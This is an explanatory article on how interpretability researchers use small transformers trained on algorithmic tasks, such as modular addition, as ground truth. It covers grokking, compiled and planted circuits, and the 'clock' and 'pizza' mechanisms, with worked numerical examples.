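# Small Models Trained on Algorithmic Tasks as Ground Truth for Interpretability

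## What does it mean to know how a trained network works?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. They do much of their testing on very small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus), composing permutations, and listing the legal moves in the board game Othello. Mathematics or the rules of the game determine the right answer for every input, and the networks are small enough that researchers have analyzed several of them and described how they work. The field therefore uses these networks as "ground truth", or known answers against which to check methods that people want to use on large language models. How useful these checks are depends on what "knowing how a network works" means,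 and people use the phrase for several different things.

### The parts of a small network

Most of these networks are small transformers, the architecture that underlies chatbots. A good example is the one that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its input is three symbols: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network first looks up each symbol's embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. The embeddings start out random, and any order among those of different numbers comes from training.

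An attention layer then moves information between positions. At the equals sign, each of four attention heads computes a weight for every position in the input and brings in the weighted average of the vectors there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons comes next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU matters because it is nonlinear, and a stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could.

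Attention and MLP layers both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel between the components. A final matrix turns this vector into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the prediction.

The network starts with random weights and processes examples whose answers the trainer knows. The loss is a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the right answers. Gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Many trainers add weight decay, which also pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if that helps keep the loss low. A finished network needs explaining because people choose the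 task, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the weights.

### Grokking

Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks became popular partly because they can start to generalise long after they have fit their training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the unseen half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. The team called this delayed generalisation grokking.

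The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When networks learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay helped more than any other intervention tested, and cut the data the network needed by more than half compared with most of the others. On some tasks, the networks never generalised. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

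Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of their modular addition network to find out why its test accuracy jumped. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found that the jump came late in a gradual process. The network first memorised its examples, then built a general mechanism while the memorised answers were still in place. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised part. Test accuracy rose sharply only during this last stage, when the general mechanism already existed.

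In their set-up, networks without regularisation (weight decay or some similar restraint) did not grok, but Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for their million-step example, so this is not a universal rule. Grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks.

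A checkpoint is the saved weights of a network at one moment of training. When a network groks, a checkpoint from just before the jump in test accuracy and one from long after it both answer the training questions perfectly, but the earlier one relies heavily on memorised answers and the later one hardly at all. An explanation of one checkpoint therefore can't serve as an answer key for another until someone has checked that it holds there too.

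### Right answers and the route to them

Task truth is the correct output for every input. For addition modulo 113, it is a table of 12,769 sums that anyone can write out. Task truth is easily confused with mechanism truth, which is what a particular trained network computes between its input and its output. The table of sums doesn't include that information.

The modular addition network gives the same answers as a programmer's method but computes them very differently, so a perfect test score could not have revealed the difference. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The trained network's embeddings instead place each number at angles around several circles. Its middle layers combine the angles using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, and its last step favours the answer whose angle matches. In *Tracr*, Lindner,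 Kramár and colleagues (2023) cite this network as an example of how regularly networks find solutions that surprise researchers.

More than one mechanism can perform even a trivial task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, give the example of adding three numbers. A network could add two of them and then the third, or add all three in a single operation. Gradient descent produces a network that uses one of these methods, or some other method, and only the description of that method is true of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses this fact experimentally. It takes several visibly different programs for the same task and trains transformers to follow each one, so the experimenter knows that the resulting networks do the task in different ways.

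Knowledge of a network also varies in depth. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that establish what a model does, methods that find where the relevant information is, and methods that show how the computation produces the behaviour. Knowledge of the outputs is the shallowest. It can be complete for modular addition, since a computer can quickly run all 12,769 input pairs, but testing a language model covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

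A deeper kind of knowledge is knowing which intermediate quantities a network represents. Researchers usually look for these with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. In the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues could do this without training a probe, by projecting the activity of the 512 neurons onto directions they had found in the output weights. These projections matched the sine and cosine of the summed angles, with over 90% of the variance explained. A match like this shows that the information is present, but not how the neurons produced it. A probe may also read a quantity that the network never uses.

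The deepest level is an account of the full computation, covering every step from embeddings to logits in enough detail that a person could carry out the steps and get the network's answers by the same method. Researchers often present such an account as a circuit, the subset of components and connections that performs the computation. Barez and colleagues warn that these accounts are often incomplete, because an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that operate in parallel.

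### Why testers want an answer key

When an automated method proposes a circuit for a network's behaviour, researchers usually check it by ablation. They remove or replace the activity of everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. This check is not decisive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four discovery methods had produced for tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the standard score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well. The replacement disturbs the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well by tolerating the disturbance. The team also ran the comparison on networks whose circuits were known in advance. The score sometimes ranked an inferior circuit above the true one, an error they could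 detect only because they knew the true circuit.

Careful human analysis of a large model can also be unreliable as ground truth. Method developers had often scored their tools against a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name of the other person in the story. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) intervened on the model's components one at a time and found that some parts outside the circuit affected the output more than some parts inside it. Intervening on the first MLP layer had the largest effect they mention, changing the output 99.9% of the time. The published circuit omits this layer because the original analysis had not studied it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain unique or provably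 correct circuits for real-world transformers.

Lindner and colleagues compare developing interpretability methods without networks that are already understood to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. Researchers can get a network with a known mechanism by planting the mechanism themselves, or by training a small network in the ordinary way and working out what it does.

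### Planted models

Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Tracr, a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each item of a sequence separately becomes an MLP block, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

One example program in the Tracr paper computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. For *xacx*, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each letter 1 if it is an *x* and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the program into a graph, works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into a block of weights and assigns the blocks to layers. The finished model has a residual stream of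 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. No analysis is needed to find out how the model works, because its weights were compiled from the program.

The drawback is that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more natural by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original layer outputs. On a sorting program, the compressed model kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the similarity of its layer outputs to the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they matched in direction. The model appeared to have changed how it encoded each item's target position, from a separate slot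 for every position to a single number. So even a small amount of tightly constrained training meant that the original program no longer described the model exactly. The team recommends treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

InterpBench, a collection introduced by Gupta and colleagues, instead consists of ordinary-looking transformers trained to follow a causal diagram that the researcher picked beforehand. The basic technique, interchange intervention training, swaps activity between two runs. Suppose the diagram for adding three numbers is "add the first two, then add the third", and the inputs are (2, 3, 4) and (10, 20, 30). If the intermediate sum in the first run, 5, is replaced with the one from the second run, 30, the diagram gives 34. The trainer makes the same swap in the network, at the component that is supposed to hold the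 intermediate sum, and penalises any output other than 34. A network that added the numbers in some other way would still output 9, and training would push it towards following the diagram.

With only the first penalty, the trainer never swaps activity in components outside the diagram, so those components can contribute to the output undetected. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when the trainer swaps activity in them. They used this strict version to build 86 models, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. They trained the 16 main models until each passed every swap of both kinds on validation data.

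To see whether the resulting networks resembled ordinary ones, the team compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix across models trained in different ways on the letter-counting task. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They also ran an automatic circuit finder on models for five tasks, disabled the parts it rejected, and calculated how closely each model's accuracy tracked that of an ordinarily trained model.

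| How the network came about | Divergence of weights from an ordinary network | Correlation with an ordinary network under the circuit finder |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Plain interchange training | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Strict training removes most of what makes compiled weights unusual. The plain version produces weights slightly closer to those of an ordinary network, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to draw conclusions from. The weight comparison is also limited because it covers only one task and uses histograms, which ignore where each weight sits. Two networks could have identical histograms and compute entirely different things. A low divergence shows that a tool tested on these models will not be thrown off by large numbers of zero weights, but not whether training would ever arrive at the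 planted mechanism on its own.

The planted circuits have a weakness too. When the team set components to zero instead of swapping their activity, parts outside the circuit affected the output in eight of the 16 main models. In a model that compares counts of opening and closing tokens, half of the outside components changed the output at least 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers distrust zeroing because it pushes a network into states it never otherwise enters. This objection to zeroing is plausible, but it means that a trained-in mechanism is certain only under the kinds of intervention used in training, a limit that compiled models don't have. InterpBench is still in use, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 annotated circuits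 from it to grade AI agents.

### Naturally trained models

A naturally trained model is rewarded only for right answers, with no mechanism imposed on it, so whatever mechanism it has is one that training produces. A planted mechanism may not be. But researchers have to find the trained model's mechanism before they can use it as ground truth, and that ground truth is only as good as their analysis. Lindner and colleagues regard reverse-engineered circuits as more realistic than their own compiled ones, but note that finding them takes a lot of work and that even careful accounts can turn out incomplete or wrong. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the input. Later work had to amend the original account of these heads to explain the behaviour of even small transformers with attention layers and no MLPs.

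The two sources of ground truth raise different doubts. Real networks may not work the way a planted model does. With a natural model, the analyst may have missed something, or a rival explanation may fit the network equally well. The modular addition network is one of the most thoroughly analysed natural models, and the trigonometric account of it explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

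## How does a trained network add numbers modulo a prime?

Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric account mainly from one network, which they trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The account describes the network after grokking.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because people do much the same when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The hour hand turns through the angle for 10 and then the angle for 3, which leaves it at 1 without a separate step to subtract 12.

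### The steps of the clock

The embedding places each number on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus. With *k* = 1 the numbers go round the circle once, in order, and with *k* = 14 they go round 14 times. The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. The embedding is a lookup table, so training can set these values directly and the network doesn't have to calculate them.

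The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points into the point for the summed angle. Writing A and B for the angles of *a* and *b*, the identities are:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Angles that differ by a full turn mark the same point on a circle, so adding angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

Finally, the output weights compare this point with the point for every possible answer *c*. They multiply the two cosines, multiply the two sines and add the results, which gives cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). This is 1 when *c* is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The cosine and sine for a given *c* never change, so the network can store them as weights, which makes this step linear. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds the resulting cosines to get the logit for *c*.

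### An example with modulus 7

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. Each number is a seventh of a turn (51.4°) further round than the last, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62

sine of the sum = (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975) = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78

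The point (0.62, 0.78) is at 51.4°, the position of the number 1, and 8 does leave remainder 1 on division by 7. The table gives the score of every candidate answer at this frequency and at the other two that modulus 7 allows. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1.)

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
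| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but it also gives two wrong answers a score of 0.62. Those two wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so their scores cancel when the frequencies are added together.

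### Why one frequency is not enough at 113

At any single frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, against 1 for the right one. Because 113 is prime, the numbers fill all 113 positions on the circle whatever the frequency, so some wrong answer is always right next to the correct one. At frequency 14, the closest wrong answers are the numbers 8 away from the right one, since 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113.

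The right answer would still have the highest logit, so accuracy could be perfect. But the loss would be high, because it depends on probabilities, and a gap of 0.0015 between two logits makes those two answers almost equally probable. A network could widen the gap by multiplying all its logits by a large number, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

Adding frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one more efficiently. Nanda and colleagues show this with the frequencies their network uses, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, for a total close to zero, while the right answer totals 2. These two frequencies barely separate the right answer from answers that are off by 16, which score 0.994 and 0.961. Adding frequency 52, where those answers score about −0.65,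 lowers their total to 1.30, compared with 3 for the right answer. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the best wrong answer would score 2.59 and the right one 5, a gap more than 1,500 times as wide as with one frequency.

The choice of these five frequencies seems arbitrary, and networks that start from different random weights end up with different sets. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes which frequencies a network ends up with to a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces waves at all.

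### Evidence from the weights and activations

The Fourier transform can express any list of 113 numbers, even random ones, as a constant plus cosine and sine waves at 56 frequencies. Describing a network's weights with waves is therefore evidence of structure only if few frequencies are needed. Random embeddings would contain all 56 in roughly equal amounts. In the trained embeddings, Nanda and colleagues found only six of notable size, and the later layers make significant use of just five, which the researchers call the key frequencies.

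The same pattern appears in the rest of the network. One attention head's weights repeat at frequency 35, and the first MLP neuron's activity repeats at frequency 42. The logits, as a function of both inputs, could contain 12,769 wave components, but only 20 are significant. These 20 are the four products of sines and cosines in the identities, once for each key frequency.

The output weights closely match the last step of the clock. The matrix that turns the activity of the 512 neurons into 113 logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each wave depends on its own direction in the neurons' activity, so the team could check what the network computes there. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B. The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite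 sign, and these sizes are within about 2% of each other. Across the ten directions, a single sine or cosine of the summed angle explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance.

The 95% figure for the logits comes from fitting a formula with five adjustable numbers, one per key frequency, to about 1.44 million logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

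### Removing parts of the computation

A good fit could still describe something that doesn't affect the network's answer, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the sines and cosines of summed angles in those formulas | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
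| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it.

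*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran a similar check on networks that add modulo 31. It ranked the frequencies by the size of the first-layer weights, kept or removed the top ones, and compared the effect with that of keeping or removing random frequencies as a control. These networks also relied on a small set of frequencies.

In three rows of the table the loss falls, so the discarded activity was making the answers slightly worse. This is good evidence that the clock produces the right answers. But the clock is a simplified version of the network, because the real network computes the discarded activity too. The team also leaves out the small contribution of the direct path that carries information around the MLP layer. Cutting that path raises the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ but doesn't change the accuracy.

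### Tracking the clock during training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much each one relied on them. They defined two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves the clock uses at the key frequencies, plus a constant, remain in the logits. It is low if the clock already works well without the rest of the network's output.
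- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies have gone. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so losing a few should hardly affect them. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network is using the clock even for sums it once memorised.

With these measures, the team could date the three stages of grokking. Over the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the training and test losses barely moved. The test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights fell sharply. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the clock never formed.

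Barez and colleagues call grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. They also point out that researchers usually derive these measures by analyzing the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching a new network train wouldn't yet know which frequencies to track, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when test performance will jump.

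An earlier write-up of the project, Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), adds two complications. The excluded loss depends partly on the test pairs, because its calculation uses all the pairs to estimate the size of each wave. Also, when training continued to 50,000 epochs, at around epoch 43,000 the network began to give significant attention to the equals sign, which it had been ignoring. Nanda and Lieberum had no explanation for this change and analysed a checkpoint from before it.

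### Other networks trained on the same task

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. All four used the clock, with three or four key frequencies each. One used frequencies 40, 44 and 53, none of which the original network used. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it, as before. So the general method carries over between networks, but anyone using one as ground truth has to find that network's frequencies separately.

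The team also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. They conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some version of the clock, but the formula fits some networks better than others. It explains 99.0% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 63.9% for one trained on 80%. The second network still gets more than 99.95% of its test answers right, and the sines and cosines of the summed angles are clearly present in its neurons, with 94.1% of the variance explained on average. But the formula does not account for more than a third of the variance in its logits, so the clock is a less complete explanation of how this network works.

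### How the network multiplies

The first and last steps of the clock are linear, but the middle step has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Zhong and colleagues stress that the clock needs this multiplication and that attention can provide it. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by a weight, and here the weights depend on both inputs. The weight on *a* is close to 0.5 plus a multiple of (cos A − cos B), and the weight on *b* is close to 0.5 minus the same amount. If the vectors also carry cos A and cos B, the weighted sum contains a multiple of (cos A − cos B)², which expands to include a term in cos A cos B.

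Two of the four heads in the main network work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The varying parts of the other two heads cancel out, and together those two heads only make the embeddings larger. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mostly from the ReLU neurons.

ReLU can produce products because it bends. Squaring cos A + cos B gives a term in cos A cos B, and other bent functions do something similar. Nanda and Lieberum give a numerical approximation:

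ReLU(0.5 + cos A + cos B) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos A + 0.695 cos B + 0.43 cos A cos B

Only the last term is useful. Real neurons are even messier. The first neuron in the network contains −10 cos A cos B, +38 sin A sin B and several other terms, so it is far from the balanced combination in the identity. That combination appears only when the output weights add many neurons together and the unwanted terms cancel.

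Nanda and colleagues studied how this happens by recording each neuron's activity on all the input pairs, rather than by working it out from the weights. They fitted each neuron's activity with a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula explained more than 85% of the variance, and the table above shows that replacing those neurons with their formulas hardly changed the loss. This establishes what the neurons output, but not why their input weights lead to those outputs or why the unwanted terms cancel so well. Nanda and Lieberum describe the details of the multiplication as "highly convoluted". They also found a group of neurons that are always active, so ReLU doesn't change their values, and were not sure what those neurons are for.

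Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that this explanation treats the MLP layer as a black box. They later explained the layer in a related kind of network by showing that the sum over its neurons approximates an integral. The networks they studied have fixed attention weights, so the attention heads cannot multiply anything. Zhong and colleagues had found that such a network also places its numbers on circles, but adds them by a different method, which they call the pizza.

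## Do differently built networks solve modular addition in another way?

Learned attention weights are one way to do the multiplication that the clock needs. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what a network does without them, so they trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary learned attention. In Model A, they replaced every attention weight with the constant 1, so each head simply adds up the vectors at the two positions. Both models place their numbers on circles and reach 100% accuracy, but the team concluded that Model B uses the clock and Model A uses the pizza. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two models, but the rest of it assigns them this way round.)

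The models have the same width, number of heads and number of neurons as the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Their input is just the two numbers, without an equals sign. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, while the earlier network trained on 30% of its pairs. Zhong and colleagues chose the small modulus and the large training share to speed up training. When they added an equals sign, the results were very similar.

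### Averaging two points on a circle

A clock face, where the modulus is 12, shows how the pizza algorithm works. The midpoint of the straight line between 2 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 2.5. The midpoint between 1 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. Both pairs add up to 5, and the direction of each midpoint is half that sum.

The pairs 10 + 7 and 9 + 8 also leave 5, because 17 is 12 more than 5. Their midpoints lie towards 8.5, opposite 2.5. So all the pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The name comes from the thin slices around these lines, with two opposite slices for each answer.

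In symbols, let *w* stand for 2π*k*/*p*, the angle between one number and the next. The standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines give:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a point on the circle at half the sum of the two angles. The factor in front depends only on how far apart the two numbers are, and its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from that point.

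### Doubling the angle

The network still has to get from half the summed angle to the whole of it. Doubling the angle does this and also removes the ambiguity between opposite sides, since twice a half turn is a full turn. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and the difference is never more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates *x* and *y*, then:

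|*x*| − |*y*| ≈ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

(|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2 ≈ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))

The second line is the same calculation with the axes turned by 45°. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values easily, because |*x*| equals ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The last step is the same as in the clock, and the logit for a candidate answer *c* is:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

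The clock's logit is the second factor alone.

The method also works for the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1. The midpoint of the points for 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27). The first formula gives 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29, and the second gives (0.83 − 0.29)/√2 = 0.38. The point (0.29, 0.38) lies at about 53°. The correct answer, 1, is at 51.4°, and the next closest candidates are at 0° and 102.9°, so the approximation error is far too small to change the answer.

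Real networks use many more terms than this. The team examined the weights of a related network that has two hidden layers and no attention. For one of its circles, the network uses 44 neurons in the first hidden layer. As the input point goes once round the circle, the weighted sum of these neurons' outputs goes through almost exactly two cosine waves, so the angle has doubled. The second hidden layer's ReLU was unnecessary. Without it, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷.

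Other circuits could produce the same logits. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of the sines and cosines of two angles that treats both angles alike must contain the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). They therefore define the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits instead of by the neurons that produce it. Calling a network a pizza thus describes it in less detail than a full account of its weights would.

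### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the circle once it has averaged them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it. At frequency 1, two numbers that differ by 29 have a distance factor of about 0.027, while a number added to itself has a factor of 1. The gap between the logits of the right answer and its neighbours is already small at a single frequency. Because the factor multiplies every logit, that gap shrinks to about 2.7% of its full size when the inputs differ by 29.

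Having several circles helps because different pairs are opposite each other at different frequencies. The table applies the formula to Model A's three main circles, which have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. It shows the distance factor for pairs of equal numbers and for the differences that are weakest on each circle. If the circles have equal weight, the total is the logit of the right answer.

| Difference between *a* and *b* | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
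|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

The lowest total for any difference is 26. Every pair gets a usable signal from at least one circle, although the logits still vary by a factor of more than three.

Model A's embeddings also contain three further circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between any two numbers, so two numbers that were almost half a turn apart are now almost a full turn apart, which puts them next to each other. The midpoint on the new circle also lies on the line at the full summed angle, so the network doesn't have to double anything. If *w* still belongs to the main circle, the accompanying circle contributes:

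−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

At frequency 1, the first factor is 0.999 when the two numbers differ by 29, while the main circle gives only 0.027. The first factor is −1 when the numbers are equal, so the accompanying circle then counts against the right answer. The accompanying circles are useful only as a correction, and the three of them alone give 16.7% accuracy.

The finished network hardly depends on the accompanying circles. The paper gives two figures for Model A's accuracy with only its three main circles, 91.4% in the main text and 99.7% in a footnote and an appendix, and does not reconcile them. By the second figure, the accompanying circles matter for only 0.3% of pairs. They seem to matter more earlier in training. Removing one from another constant-attention network after 600 epochs reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The team guesses that these circles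 form early to make up for the weak pairs, and that weight decay later prunes them until they have little effect on the answers.

### Evidence from the two models

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the methods apart. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. If the network only uses the sum of the two vectors, the same change to either one has the same effect. The clock multiplies the vectors together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the two responses generally differ. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two responses, averaged over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*.

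The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 when the logit depends only on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts for a single circle, and near 1 when the difference hardly matters.

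| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% or 99.7% | 100% |

Model A's gradient symmetry rules out the clock but doesn't establish the pizza. Constant attention adds the two vectors together before the neurons receive them, so the architecture almost guarantees nearly equal responses, and many other methods that start from the sum would produce them too. Distance irrelevance is more specific, and the team treats it as the deciding measure for the pizza.

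They also tested single circles. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to keep only two directions of the embedding at a time, with one circle in each pair of directions. With only one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all input pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as expected from the pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

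The most direct comparison is to fit both formulas to all of Model A's roughly 205,000 logits, with one circle in place at a time. The pizza formula explains 99.18%, 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance for the three circles, which is good evidence for the pizza. The clock formula explains between 75.38% and 75.62%, but this is no evidence for the clock, because the two formulas share the factor cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance.

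Model B fits its own formula less closely. When only one circle is left, the logits of its right answers vary with the sum *a* + *b*, although under the clock formula they would all be equal. The team suspects that the model adds the angles almost perfectly but that, with only one circle, its last step of comparing the result with the candidate answers is imperfect.

### Changing the strength of attention

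Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between these two extremes to see what determines which method a network learns. They introduced a setting called the attention rate, which mixes each learned attention weight with the constant 1. At a rate of 0 the network has constant attention like Model A, and at 1 it has ordinary attention like Model B. They drew the rate at random, keeping the width at 128 in one set of runs and varying it between 32 and 512 in another. They discarded runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs.

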